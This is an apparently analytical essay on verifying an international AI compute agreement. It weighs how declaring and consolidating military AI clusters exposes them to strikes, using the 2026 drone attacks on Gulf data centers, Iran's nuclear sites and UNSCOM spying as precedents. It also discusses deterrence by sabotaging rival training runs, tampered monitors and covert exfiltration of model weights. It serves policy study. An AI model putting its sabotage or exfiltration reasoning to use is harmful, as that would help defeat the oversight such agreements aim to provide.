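A ministry that declares only a national total, or exempts the chips on its warships, is mostly trying to keep enemies with missiles from learning where its chips are. An agreement could endanger its clusters in two ways. Disclosure reveals their locations to an enemy. Consolidation, which the MIRI draft also requires, moves chips from many small sites to a few large ones, so a single strike can destroy more of them. A ministry could do either without the other, by declaring forty small sites without merging them or by secretly merging them into one.

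### Strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli attack in February. The Uptime Institute, which advises the data center industry, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

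| Date in 2026 | Site | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two AWS data centers in the UAE, one in Bahrain | Structures, power supply, water from fire suppression |
| About a month later | An AWS facility in Bahrain, an Oracle data center in Dubai | A fire in Bahrain, extent undisclosed at both |
| 18 and 21 July | A telephone company's data center at Askar, Bahrain, which houses AWS equipment | Visible from space, extent unknown |
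| 22 and 24 July | An AWS data center at Zallaq, Bahrain | Visible from space, extent unknown |

The July entries come from Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon*, a French summary of a Bloomberg investigation that compared Iranian photographs with European satellite images. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* describes the fire in Bahrain. The Oracle strike appears in the Modern War Institute's *Data center warfare*, by two scholars at the US Naval War College.

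The March attack knocked out two of the three "availability zones" in AWS's UAE region. A zone is a group of data centers with its own power and network connections, kept separate so that one zone can fail without the others. Customers elsewhere noticed little. But AWS was later unable to restore its Bahrain facility or one of the UAE zones, and it said the damage had exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*. All the zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of each other. That distance protects them from sharing a fire or flood, but a country with long-range drones can strike all of them in one morning.

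Iran confirmed after the March strikes that it had targeted Amazon's cloud. In July it said it had attacked the Bahrain sites because Amazon supported US military operations, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon data centers hit in Iran strikes, satellite images show*. A spokesman for the Revolutionary Guards called the target a major information-processing asset of the enemy. Amazon declined to comment.

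Iran was able to target Amazon's data centers even though no treaty had given it their addresses. Amazon announced its Bahrain region in 2019 and said that it consisted of three zones, but the company does not usually disclose how many data centers it has. *Data centres are war targets now* (2026) reports that in March Tasnim, an Iranian news agency close to the state, listed 29 offices, data centers and research sites of American technology companies in four countries, including five of Amazon's. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told the Associated Press in *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) that data centers are massive and hard to hide.

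The attacks on Askar are especially relevant to a ministry that rents its computing. Iran attacked the building twice, although it belongs to Batelco, Bahrain's telephone company, and AWS was only a tenant. Leaving AWS's name off a register would not have protected the building.

The strikes show that an attacker can hit a large commercial site that nobody has declared. They are poor evidence about hidden military clusters, because Amazon sells its services to the public and was not trying to conceal where it provides them. They also suggest that an attacker who knows a site's address still wants other information. During the fighting, the US government cited national security in asking two satellite companies, Planet Labs and Vantor, to limit the release of pictures of the region. Current pictures could help Iran decide whether to strike a site again. A register that a state kept updating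 in wartime, with certificates for destroyed chips, would show the damage more accurately, so an agreement would need a rule for suspending updates about a site under attack.

### Iran's declared nuclear sites

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program on 13 June 2025, nine months before the Gulf strikes, and American bombers joined in on 22 June. The main targets were the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran had declared all three to the IAEA, whose inspectors visited them regularly. Opponents of a chip register can therefore cite them as a very strong example of declared sites coming under attack.

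Iranian officials accused the agency of leaking confidential information to Israel, including the names of nuclear scientists, and of giving the attackers a pretext with a critical report it issued on 31 May. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, denied that it had prepared the way for an attack. He said that the report contained little new information, that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb, and that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities.

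No outside body has publicly confirmed the leak. The attackers did not need the IAEA to tell them where the sites were. An Iranian exile group revealed Natanz in August 2002, before Iran declared it. Iran told the IAEA about Fordow in September 2009, apparently after learning that Western intelligence agencies had already found it. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said after the raid that a small American team had studied Fordow for more than 15 years, starting with photographs of its construction. He had an interest in crediting his own analysts, but the dates support his account.

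Israel also killed at least 14 nuclear scientists and many senior commanders during the war, several of them at home. It found them without any declaration to work from, and an intelligence service able to do that could also find an undeclared uranium plant. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor under IAEA inspection, and in 2007 it bombed a reactor that Syria had not declared. Israel seems to have chosen its targets by what they could produce, whether or not their owners had declared them.

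Declarations may also have helped the attackers rank targets. The IAEA's quarterly reports on Iran, which usually reached the press within hours, listed which plants were enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade, and how much they had made. Israel and the United States had other sources too, so nobody outside their governments can say how much the reports added. In a chip register, the equivalent entries would be the number of chips and how they are connected.

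The attack badly disrupted inspections. Iran's parliament voted within days to suspend cooperation, the president signed the law on 2 July, and the remaining inspectors left that week. Some returned in late August to Bushehr, a power reactor that had not been attacked. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections, but European governments brought back United Nations sanctions later that month, and in November Iran declared the agreement void. By then inspectors had still not seen the bombed enrichment plants, and the agency could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. The attack also prevented inspectors from visiting a new enrichment site that Iran had announced the day before the war.

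The attackers therefore lost a lot of knowledge about what survived. A state that values its view of a rival's clusters would also lose knowledge if it bombed one, which gives the owner some protection. That protection is weaker when the attacker gives nothing in return for what it sees. Israel was not exchanging declarations with Iran, and under the MIRI draft the United States and China would see every other member's sites whether or not those members saw theirs.

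### The lists that India and Pakistan exchange

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites for over three decades without either attacking a listed one. Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto signed the agreement on 31 December 1988. Pakistan had feared for several years that India would copy the Osirak raid and bomb its enrichment plant at Kahuta. The agreement took effect in January 1991 and has two parts:

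- Each country gives the other the latitude and longitude of its nuclear installations every 1 January, and reports any change.
- Each promises not to take part, directly or indirectly, in any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's installations.

The definition covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of radioactive material, so it includes plants that make material for weapons. It does not mention warhead stores. The lists are secret, and neither country inspects the other. After the first exchange in 1992, press reports claimed that each side had left out an enrichment plant.

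The two countries made their 35th consecutive exchange on 1 January 2026. They had continued the exchanges through the Kargil war of 1999, the mobilisation of 2001–02, the Mumbai attacks of 2008, and the air strikes of 2019. In May 2025 they fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft in their most serious fighting in decades. India hit the air base at Sargodha, close to the Kirana Hills, where many analysts believe Pakistan has stored nuclear weapons. When rumours spread that India had also struck the hills, an Indian air marshal denied it and thanked the reporter for telling him that they housed a nuclear installation. The IAEA reported no release of radiation.

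This record shows that giving an enemy the coordinates of a site does not always lead to an attack on it, and that an exchange can survive several crises if the two governments ask little of each other. It does not show that the promise prevented an attack, because the two countries might have left each other's reactors alone without any agreement. Throughout the exchange, both have had nuclear weapons or could have assembled them quickly, and bombing a reactor could spread radioactive fallout over the attacker's own people. Each probably already knew where most of the other's plants were, and if both did leave out a plant in 1992, they were least willing to disclose the sites for which disclosure mattered most.

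Attacking a data center would release no fallout, so a rival would have one less reason to spare it than to spare a nuclear facility. The rival's restraint would have to depend more on fear of retaliation or on the wish to keep exchanging declarations.

### Authors who want clusters to be vulnerable

India and Pakistan paired their lists with a promise not to attack, while some proposals for AI pair such lists with a threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tries to achieve AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and this prospect should deter states from trying.

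The sabotage could start with spying and covert interference with a training run. If that failed, a rival might launch a cyberattack on the power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the data center. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to keep this threat credible and to discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage. They also suggest building large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. The threat works only if rivals can find a project and reach it, so it would fail against a secret cluster deep inside a mountain.

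Scher and colleagues build the same logic into their draft treaty. They want to limit "breakout", in which a state abandons the agreement and tries to finish a superintelligent system before anyone can stop it. Consolidated chips, they write, are "easier to surveil and strike in a crisis of confidence". A government that expects a strike on its chips to succeed has less reason to attempt a breakout. Article XII provides for protective action if a party persists in violating the agreement, and Scher and colleagues note that chips in declared facilities would be easier to destroy. Unlike Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, they choose not to require remote sites, partly because they expect a data center could be shut down without much collateral damage.

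A defense ministry has an excellent reason to refuse the agreement, which would make its clusters easier to destroy. The paper counts that as a benefit, but the ministry would have to trust its rivals to strike only when it had broken the rules. Chips that could train a forbidden model may also be running missile warning or logistics, and their location is just as useful to a rival planning an ordinary war. A rival could also strike by mistake after misreading a permitted workload as a breakout.

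Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could answer that the largest clusters are already exposed, so the ministry gives up little by declaring them. They could add that a government that is sure it can stop a rival's breakout has less need to attack early, on suspicion. Both points have some force for the biggest training sites, but neither is a reason for an intelligence agency to move 500 chips from a basement to a building that its enemies have planned how to bomb.

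In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two aims conflict because consolidation raises both the chance of detecting a violation, which helps a deal, and the observer's expected gain from attacking. In the made-up example in the previous section, no detection rate was high enough to sustain a deal once the observer's value for a conflict passed about 14.2. Making clusters easier to strike raises that value, so past some point the vulnerability meant to enforce the agreement would prevent it.

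### How much an address adds

Disclosure adds to the danger only when the rival did not already know the address. Let p be the chance that it did. If a is the chance that the rival attacks a site it knows about, s the chance that the attack succeeds, and V the site's capacity, then:

extra expected loss from disclosure = (1 − p) × a × s × V

In this illustrative example, the rival has a 95% chance of already knowing about a large site and a 30% chance of already knowing about a small one. Over the life of the agreement, the rival has a 10% chance of attacking each site it knows about, and an attack destroys the site 80% of the time.

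| | Large site | Small site |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 500 |
| Chance of destruction if undeclared | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| Chance of destruction if declared | 8% | 8% |
| Extra expected loss in H100-equivalents | 400 | 28 |

Declaration more than triples the small site's risk but hardly changes the large site's. Measured in chips, the large site still accounts for most of the extra loss because it holds far more of them. Revealing the small site's address does more harm only if each of its chips is worth more than about 14 times as much as a chip in the large site. That could be true of a cluster that runs missile warning for a whole country, but it is unlikely for one that translates documents.

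Assuming that a rival is equally likely to attack both sites favors the case for hiding the small one. A rival with few missiles may not use one on 500 chips in an ordinary office building. On the other hand, the small site may be easier to sabotage, and a foreign intelligence service that has the address can start recruiting the people who work there. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, predicts that China and Russia will be tempted to steal from AI data centers as well as sabotage them, but a street address is much less useful for theft over computer networks.

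A rival that already knows where a ministry's data centers are could use the sizes in a register to choose which to attack. Suppose it has found ten military data centers and can attack three, but doesn't know which one holds the main training cluster. If it chose at random, it would have a 30% chance of including the right one. With the register, it would pick the right one every time. A ministry might therefore lose more by publishing the chip count of a known site than by confirming its address, though officials usually fear the opposite. An agreement could let ministries report sizes in broad bands, but a rival would then learn less about whether the ministry was keeping to its limits.

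### Ten sites or one

To see the effect of consolidation, suppose a ministry has 20,000 H100-equivalents, either at one site or at ten sites with 2,000 each. The chances of discovery and destruction are the same as before, but the rival has now decided to attack. A strong rival can attack each site it knows about once, while a weak one can attack at most three. These numbers are also illustrative.

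| Expected loss in H100-equivalents | Undeclared | Declared |
|---|---|---|
| One site, either rival | 15,200 | 16,000 |
| Ten sites, strong rival | 4,800 | 16,000 |
| Ten sites, weak rival | 3,900 | 4,800 |

Against a strong rival, the ten small sites are much safer while they are secret, but disclosure removes that advantage. The ministry would then expect to lose as many chips with ten sites as with one. It would still be far less likely to lose them all, because the chance that all ten attacks succeed is about 11%, compared with 80% for an attack on the single site.

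Against a weak rival, the main danger is consolidating the chips at one site. Declaring the ten sites raises the ministry's expected loss by only 900 H100-equivalents, because the rival can attack at most three of them. Moving all the chips into one declared site raises the expected loss from 4,800 to 16,000. If anything, 16,000 is too low, because a rival with attacks left would hit the single site again, as Iran did at Zallaq and Askar.

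A ministry that fears a neighbour with a few dozen missiles should therefore object more to consolidation than to disclosure. A ministry whose enemy is a great power has good reason to object to disclosure. The MIRI draft calls for both, but it would let large data centers stay where they are, so consolidation would mainly burden agencies with small clusters.

Dispersal has drawbacks that the table leaves out. Slow links between ten sites would make it hard to train a large model with the methods of 2025, and each site needs its own guards, engineers and power supply. If the sites share a supplier, they are also easier to find than the table suggests, because a spy who reads that supplier's invoices may find them all. And some ministries face little danger of bombing. According to the Modern War Institute article, most American and Chinese data centers are on home soil, which protects them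 from all but the most aggressive attacks. The risk is much higher for a small state within drone range of its enemy, or for a great power that puts clusters in such a state.

### Hardening, air defense and promises

A ministry that has to declare a site can spend money on protecting it. Commercial operators mostly have not hardened their sites against military attack. AP noted after the March strikes that AWS's guards, fences, cameras and alarms are meant to keep out intruders. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* lists reinforced buildings, underground construction, drone jamming and air defense as possible measures. It warns that all are costly and may not stop sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply.

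The power supply and cooling system are the hardest parts of a cluster to bury. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws roughly 25 to 30 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat that must be removed. Even if the chips are under a mountain, the substation and the cooling equipment will probably be outside. At Fordow, where the enrichment halls lie deep in rock, American bombers aimed at the ventilation shafts. Depth still gave Iran some protection, because only the United States had bombs heavy enough to threaten the halls. Concrete and earth can protect a cluster well against drones, but less well against the US Air Force.

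Air defense can change the comparison between one site and ten. If missile batteries around the single site cut an attacker's chance of success from 80% to 30%, the expected loss falls from 16,000 H100-equivalents to 6,000. That is much less than ten undefended sites would lose to a strong rival, and slightly more than they would lose to a weak one. Few ministries could afford to defend all ten.

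The price of interceptors limits how far a ministry can rely on them to protect a cluster from drones. Most estimates put the cost of a Shahed drone between $20,000 and $50,000, while a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. A hundred drones would cost the attacker at most $5 million, and shooting them down with one Patriot interceptor each would cost the defender $400 million, about two-thirds of what 20,000 H100s cost in 2025. Guns, jammers and interceptor drones are far cheaper but have shorter ranges, so the ministry needs them at every site.

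A ministry may get more for its money by making the loss of a site less serious. It can replace chips if the supplier will still sell them, and it can copy its models and data to other sites in advance. AWS told customers in the Gulf to move their work to other regions, and those with copies elsewhere could do so. Planning for this is easiest for a ministry with spare capacity in a safer country, though some governments will not let classified data leave their territory.

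Promises not to attack are easy to make, and their record outside South Asia is poor. The UN Security Council condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, and the IAEA's member states later declared that an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates international law. Israel and the United States still attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. That September, Iran and several partners proposed a new IAEA resolution against such attacks, then withdrew it under American pressure.

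The law of war is also an obstacle to a pledge about clusters, because it lets a state attack an object that makes an effective contribution to its enemy's military action if destroying it brings a definite military advantage. A register that labels a data center as the defense ministry's could help an attacker justify striking it. Iran made a similar argument about Amazon without a register. The safest entry for the owner would list the chips but not the user, although the user is the detail a rival most wants when estimating the other side's military computing.

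The agreement between India and Pakistan is a better model than a general declaration because it is between two particular enemies that can each retaliate, and it covers indirect damage as well as bombs. A version for chips would need to name hacking and interference with power and cooling, since those would be the most likely attacks between the United States and China. It would also have to replace the threat in the MIRI draft, or at least limit it to proven violations. Scher and colleagues would probably resist that, because a rival that had promised not to strike would be less able to stop a breakout.

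## Whether inspectors would be used as spies

A ministry may accept that its rivals know where a cluster is and still refuse to let them inside, because inspectors have often doubled as spies. American and Soviet arms control teams routinely had an intelligence component, according to Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), and each government quietly accepted the other's. A host should assume that some inspectors will report on more than the agreement covers. The harm depends on what they can see and on whether the government that sent them wants the agreement to last.

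### American eavesdropping through UN inspections in Iraq

The best-documented abuse of inspections for spying began after the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that it did. UNSCOM borrowed many of its experts and much of its equipment from governments. It needed the help because Iraq hid most of its biological weapons program until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995.

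American intelligence agencies used UNSCOM for at least two eavesdropping operations. UNSCOM's leaders knew about one, code-named Shake the Tree, which used commercial scanners to intercept signals from the low-powered radios Iraqis carried when hiding things from inspectors.

They did not know about the other operation, which Gellman (1999) described in the *Washington Post*, relying on documents and unnamed officials. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi weapons plants and laboratories, eventually more than 300, and at first its inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in them to pick up microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops, because the narrow beams are hard to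 intercept from aircraft and satellites. They also placed some of the stations near important junctions of the Iraqi military network.

These intercepts had almost nothing to do with forbidden weapons. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in how an Iraqi army corps rotated its troops. American officials said they had considered the risk that the operation would discredit arms control, but thought discovery unlikely and wanted a source that did not depend on a multinational body. They kept the operation from UNSCOM's Swedish chairman, Rolf Ekeus, and his Australian successor, Richard Butler, but the CIA told Charles Duelfer, the American deputy to both men, so that headquarters staff would not interfere. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed the encrypted transmissions anyway. Britain intercepted his report and asked the US National Security Agency about the transmissions,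 and Gellman's sources said it got no answer.

US officials admitted to Shake the Tree in stages. In early January 1999 they described any intelligence they had received as a byproduct of the inspections, according to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999). They then confirmed that they had installed the listening equipment at UNSCOM's request, and argued that UN resolutions called for such help. The Americans gave UNSCOM the parts of the intercepts that concerned weapons and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Press reports based on sources in the UN Secretary-General's office said that information about Saddam's security services had helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes.

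After Gellman's article about the relays appeared in March, government spokesmen neither confirmed the operation nor repeated their earlier denials. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the relays apart and should have found the antennas. By July 2002 he was more critical, saying that the United States had wanted information on Iraq's security services, its conventional forces and Saddam's whereabouts, according to The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors*. He was unclear, though, about which incidents dated from his own tenure. *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq* (Aldouri, 2002) records that Iraq's ambassador promptly sent the interview to the Security Council.

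The most dramatic allegation, which has weaker support, came from Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector. He claimed that a team with nine CIA officials was in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised the attempt. CBS News noted that he did not prove all his claims. TIME reported, based on interviews with intelligence and military officials, that a Pentagon intelligence operative joined an UNSCOM team in March 1998.

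UNSCOM left Iraq just before the December strikes and never returned. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, a UN panel recommended in March 1999 that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan. UNSCOM's successor followed this advice, and its chairman, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give his staff intelligence but would get none back.

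A State Department spokesman called Iraq unique because other countries accept arms control voluntarily. Iraq's case did differ, because the United States wanted to overthrow the government it was inspecting and Iraq was not inspecting the United States in return. If American inspectors planted listening devices in a Chinese cluster, China could expel them and stop admitting others, so both countries would have a reason not to spy. But that deters only spies who expect to be caught, and the officials who approved the relay operation did not. Under the MIRI draft, countries other than the United States and China would also be closer to Iraq's position, since they would not be guaranteed a view of either one's clusters in return.

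### Why Iraq obstructed inspectors with no weapons left to hide

By 1996 Iraq had no forbidden weapons and had suspended its programs, though it hoped to revive them once sanctions ended. It still blocked inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam did this to protect himself. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the inspectors needed to visit the places where he was most exposed. The security organisation that had hidden his weapons also guarded him, so anyone who studied how it hid things would learn how it protected him. Inspectors also had reason to search the palaces where he lived, because they were large enough to conceal a weapons laboratory.

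Saddam and his senior officials discussed on tape whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly every visit that Iraq obstructed was to a palace or to the security organisation. This pattern counts against the view, shared by Baliga and Sjöström, that Saddam wanted to keep his enemies unsure whether he was armed. He could have created that doubt by obstructing visits to ordinary factories. The pattern does not rule out that Iraq was hiding weapons, since the security organisation had hidden them before. The tapes are better evidence against that, as is the failure of American searchers to find any active program after the invasion.

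American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A 2006 CIA review, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained, criticised the agency's analysts for failing to consider how events looked to "a paranoid dictatorship".

Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that, without the danger to his regime, Saddam would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and the war would not have happened. This is harder to accept, because Iraqi leaders had also come to believe that no amount of cooperation would end the sanctions, and a government that planned to restart its programs had reason to dislike permanent inspections.

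The nearest equivalent in computing is a cluster that an internal security service uses to track dissidents or protect the leadership. A government could refuse to let foreigners into such a cluster even if nobody had ever used it for forbidden training. A rival that treated the refusal as proof of cheating would repeat the mistake made about Iraq in 2003.

### Three inspections a year or seven

The Soviet Union's objection to inspectors helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs outside the country could detect underground explosions but not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to check. The two governments argued for three years about how many visits to allow.

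| Date | US request per year | Soviet offer per year |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | About 4, reportedly as 30 over seven years | A hint that even 2 or 3 might be withdrawn |

Most of these figures come from a chronology in TIME. When Moscow withdrew its offer in 1961, it said the West wanted inspections only to send in "NATO spies". The American figures for 1961 and 1962 come from a letter from Kennedy to Khrushchev, and those for April 1963 from the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. The talks also suffered from a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had indicated that two to four visits would be enough. Kennedy replied that the negotiator had mentioned only eight to ten, and the State Department's *Telegram From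 the Department of State to the Embassy* shows that American diplomats were still preparing in April to deny the lower figure.

Kennedy told Khrushchev that he was not sure he understood why inspections caused such difficulty. His own officials disagreed about how many were necessary, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Each government's number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept, and Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist.

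The gap between three and seven visits still mattered. Suppose seismographs left 50 tremors a year unexplained, ten of these were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test. Three visits would have about a 50% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have about an 81% chance. The CIA would probably have learned little from four extra trips to earthquake zones that it hadn't learned from the first three, so on these invented numbers the Soviet Union gave up a lot of assurance for little secrecy.

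In July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept the West's long-favoured fallback, a ban that left out underground tests, according to the oral-history association ADST (2016). The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain quickly agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect violations from outside each other's borders. Both superpowers then moved their testing underground, where it became routine, as the National Security Archive notes.

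A yearly quota of visits would protect an AI cluster less than it would protect a seismic zone. Most earthquakes happen far from military secrets, but an inspector at a cluster enters the secret site itself, and one visit might do serious harm.

### The American retreat on missile inspections

Some American officials liked the US demand for inspections anywhere at any time under the INF Treaty because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev's government indicated that it would accept very intrusive inspections and wanted the same access to American sites. The United States withdrew its demand that August.

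The United States retreated to protect its military secrets, and Coe and Vaynman note that even experts who usually supported arms control disliked having Soviet inspectors in sensitive American factories. The CIA suggested having no inspections. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the United States had begun considering more limited inspections in 1986, so the Soviet shift probably sped up a retreat that had already begun.

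The final treaty allowed short-notice inspections only at listed sites, starting at 20 a year and falling to 10. Up to 30 American inspectors monitored one Soviet plant, at Votkinsk in the Urals, which was building a permitted missile whose first stage was much like that of a banned one. The two sides argued over how the sensor at the gate should image missiles inside their containers, and in March 1990 Soviet officials sent three missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans image them. The treaty remained in force, and the inspectors stayed until 2001.

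Negotiators for an AI agreement could avoid the American mistake by first asking their own ministries whether they would host the inspections they plan to demand. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China can avoid the question because they can veto challenge inspections. If China proposed removing that veto, American agencies would have to consider having Chinese engineers in a classified data center, much as the Pentagon had to consider having Soviet engineers in its contractors' plants.

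### Managed access to chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most detailed rules for protecting a host's secrets. Its negotiators went through a similar reversal. In 1984 the United States proposed short-notice inspections that a host could not refuse. When the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, American defense officials began to worry about exposing their secret programs, and by 1991 Washington was asking for more limits on access. Britain helped find a compromise by running practice inspections at its own military sites, which convinced the British that a host could usually protect its secrets without turning inspectors away.

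Under the convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The host cannot refuse, but three-quarters of the executive council can stop a request they consider frivolous or abusive. The host has up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them inside the site's perimeter. Once they are inside, it can manage their access in several ways:

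- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment
- log off computers and turn off displays
- restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present
- let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all
- in exceptional cases, admit only some of the inspectors

A host that uses these restrictions must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying. The US Congress still wanted more protection, so in 1998 it passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and forbids inspectors to send chemical samples to laboratories abroad.

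In the convention's first 28 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how managed access would work between two hostile governments. Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants and weapons depots, which shows that companies and armed forces can tolerate inspections. But the hosts had chosen to declare those sites and had time to prepare them.

Several of the rules would work badly at an AI cluster. Logging off the computers protects secrets at a chemical plant without hiding the chemicals, but at a data center it hides what the inspectors came to check. The 108-hour delay is also too long. A cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents at 50% utilisation needs only about 28 hours to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so its operators could finish a forbidden run and erase the evidence in that time. The draft allows 24 hours instead. The rule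 that limits chemical analysis to listed substances is a better model, because it lets inspectors check for those substances without learning what else is in the sample.

### The 2001 biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add them. The draft would have required governments to declare biodefense programs and certain laboratories and plants. Inspectors would have visited some of these at random and investigated suspected violations, with managed access to protect secrets.

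The United States rejected the draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in July 2001, after more than six years of talks. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats but would put national security and confidential business information at risk. American drug companies had long worried that inspectors would steal trade secrets. Many other governments, including close American allies, thought the draft was worth having. The talks collapsed, and nothing has replaced the draft.

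Six weeks later the *New York Times* revealed that the United States was conducting secret biodefense research, including work on a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Critics suspected the government had rejected the protocol to protect these projects. Officials said the research was legal and purely defensive. Even if they were right, declaring the projects would have been awkward, because a rival could have mistaken them for a weapons program.

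The American argument combined both halves of the transparency-security trade-off, holding that inspections would expose too much and still not show whether a state was complying. A laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe in the equipment it uses for vaccines and then sterilise everything within hours, so an inspector may see a great deal and still find no evidence of a violation. An AI cluster can be switched to forbidden work just as quickly, but inspectors can count its chips, and its computers can keep records of their work that are hard to alter later. An agreement on clusters could therefore offer more assurance than the biological protocol, if the ministries let someone check the records.

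### What an inspector could learn or leave behind at a cluster

An inspector would see some ordinary military information. The building's layout shows where the power enters, where the cooling equipment stands and how the guards work, which would help a saboteur. Staff badges and shift patterns would help a foreign agency decide whom to recruit.

The network design is more specific to AI. The way an operator connects thousands of chips affects how quickly the chips can train a large model, and companies treat good designs as trade secrets. A rival could copy a design or use it to find the few switches whose failure would stop the whole cluster.

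Inspectors might learn about workloads without reading any code. Training a model uses power in a different pattern from running it, and traffic between chips changes with the model's size and how operators have divided it. A sensor that records only electricity use may therefore show when an agency started a training run or when demand for its intelligence tools rose before a military operation. Daley warns that better AI analysis helps inspectors detect violations but also lets them infer more about everything else. A rival could keep readings that look harmless today and learn more from them in five years using better analysis.

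The greatest loss would be a model's weights, because anyone who has them can run the model. At one byte per weight, a model with 700 billion parameters takes up about 700 gigabytes and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Searching inspectors as they leave is a reasonable defense against their carrying out such a drive, but it would not stop a transmitter that someone had hidden in the building earlier. At one megabit per second, slower than an ordinary home connection, it could send the whole model in about 65 days.

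UNSCOM's relays are the obvious precedent, since Iraq had agreed to the equipment and handled it regularly. The risk at a cluster would be greater because some proposed monitors would attach directly to the chips or their network cables. A tampered monitor could copy data, corrupt a training run or shut down a system the ministry needed in a war. Governments already have similar suspicions about the chips themselves. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and NVIDIA denied there were any.

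### Technical protections for an inspected cluster

Researchers have proposed several ways to let a rival check a cluster without learning its secrets. None has yet protected a military cluster under an international agreement.

| Protection | Readiness | Attack that worries critics most |
|---|---|---|
| AI clusters apart from other military sites | Available now, at the cost of new buildings | Theft of the model or data inside the cluster |
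| Monitoring hardware that both sides examine | Parts exist, but no device that rivals both trust | A fault hidden in a chip during design or manufacture |
| Devices that report only yes or no | Prototypes for nuclear warheads, early research for AI | False inputs from the host |
| Neutral data center for confidential checks | Could use existing computers, but no such center exists | An insider who steals from several countries at once |

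Putting clusters in separate buildings keeps inspectors away from a ministry's other secrets, but it doesn't protect the work on the chips, which may be an intelligence agency's main secret.

Examining hardware jointly addresses the fear that it has been tampered with. One side might build 1,000 monitors and let the other pick 60 at random to take apart before the rest are installed. If 50 of the 1,000 had been altered in a way the examiners could recognise, the examiners would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one altered monitor. If only one had been altered, the chance would be 6%. A cheating host would probably have to alter many monitors to disguise a large training run, but a spy may need only one, so random checks protect an inspector from a cheating host better than they protect a host from spies.

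A host can reduce the remaining danger by controlling the only cable that leads out of the building. The host reads the monitor's plain-text report before passing it on, and a digital signature lets the inspectors confirm that nobody has changed it. This would have stopped a device like UNSCOM's relays from sending recordings out by cable, though the host would also have to block radio signals. Neither measure would prevent sabotage, because a faulty monitor could damage a workload without sending anything. Critics worry most about a fault too small to find even when engineers take the chip apart.

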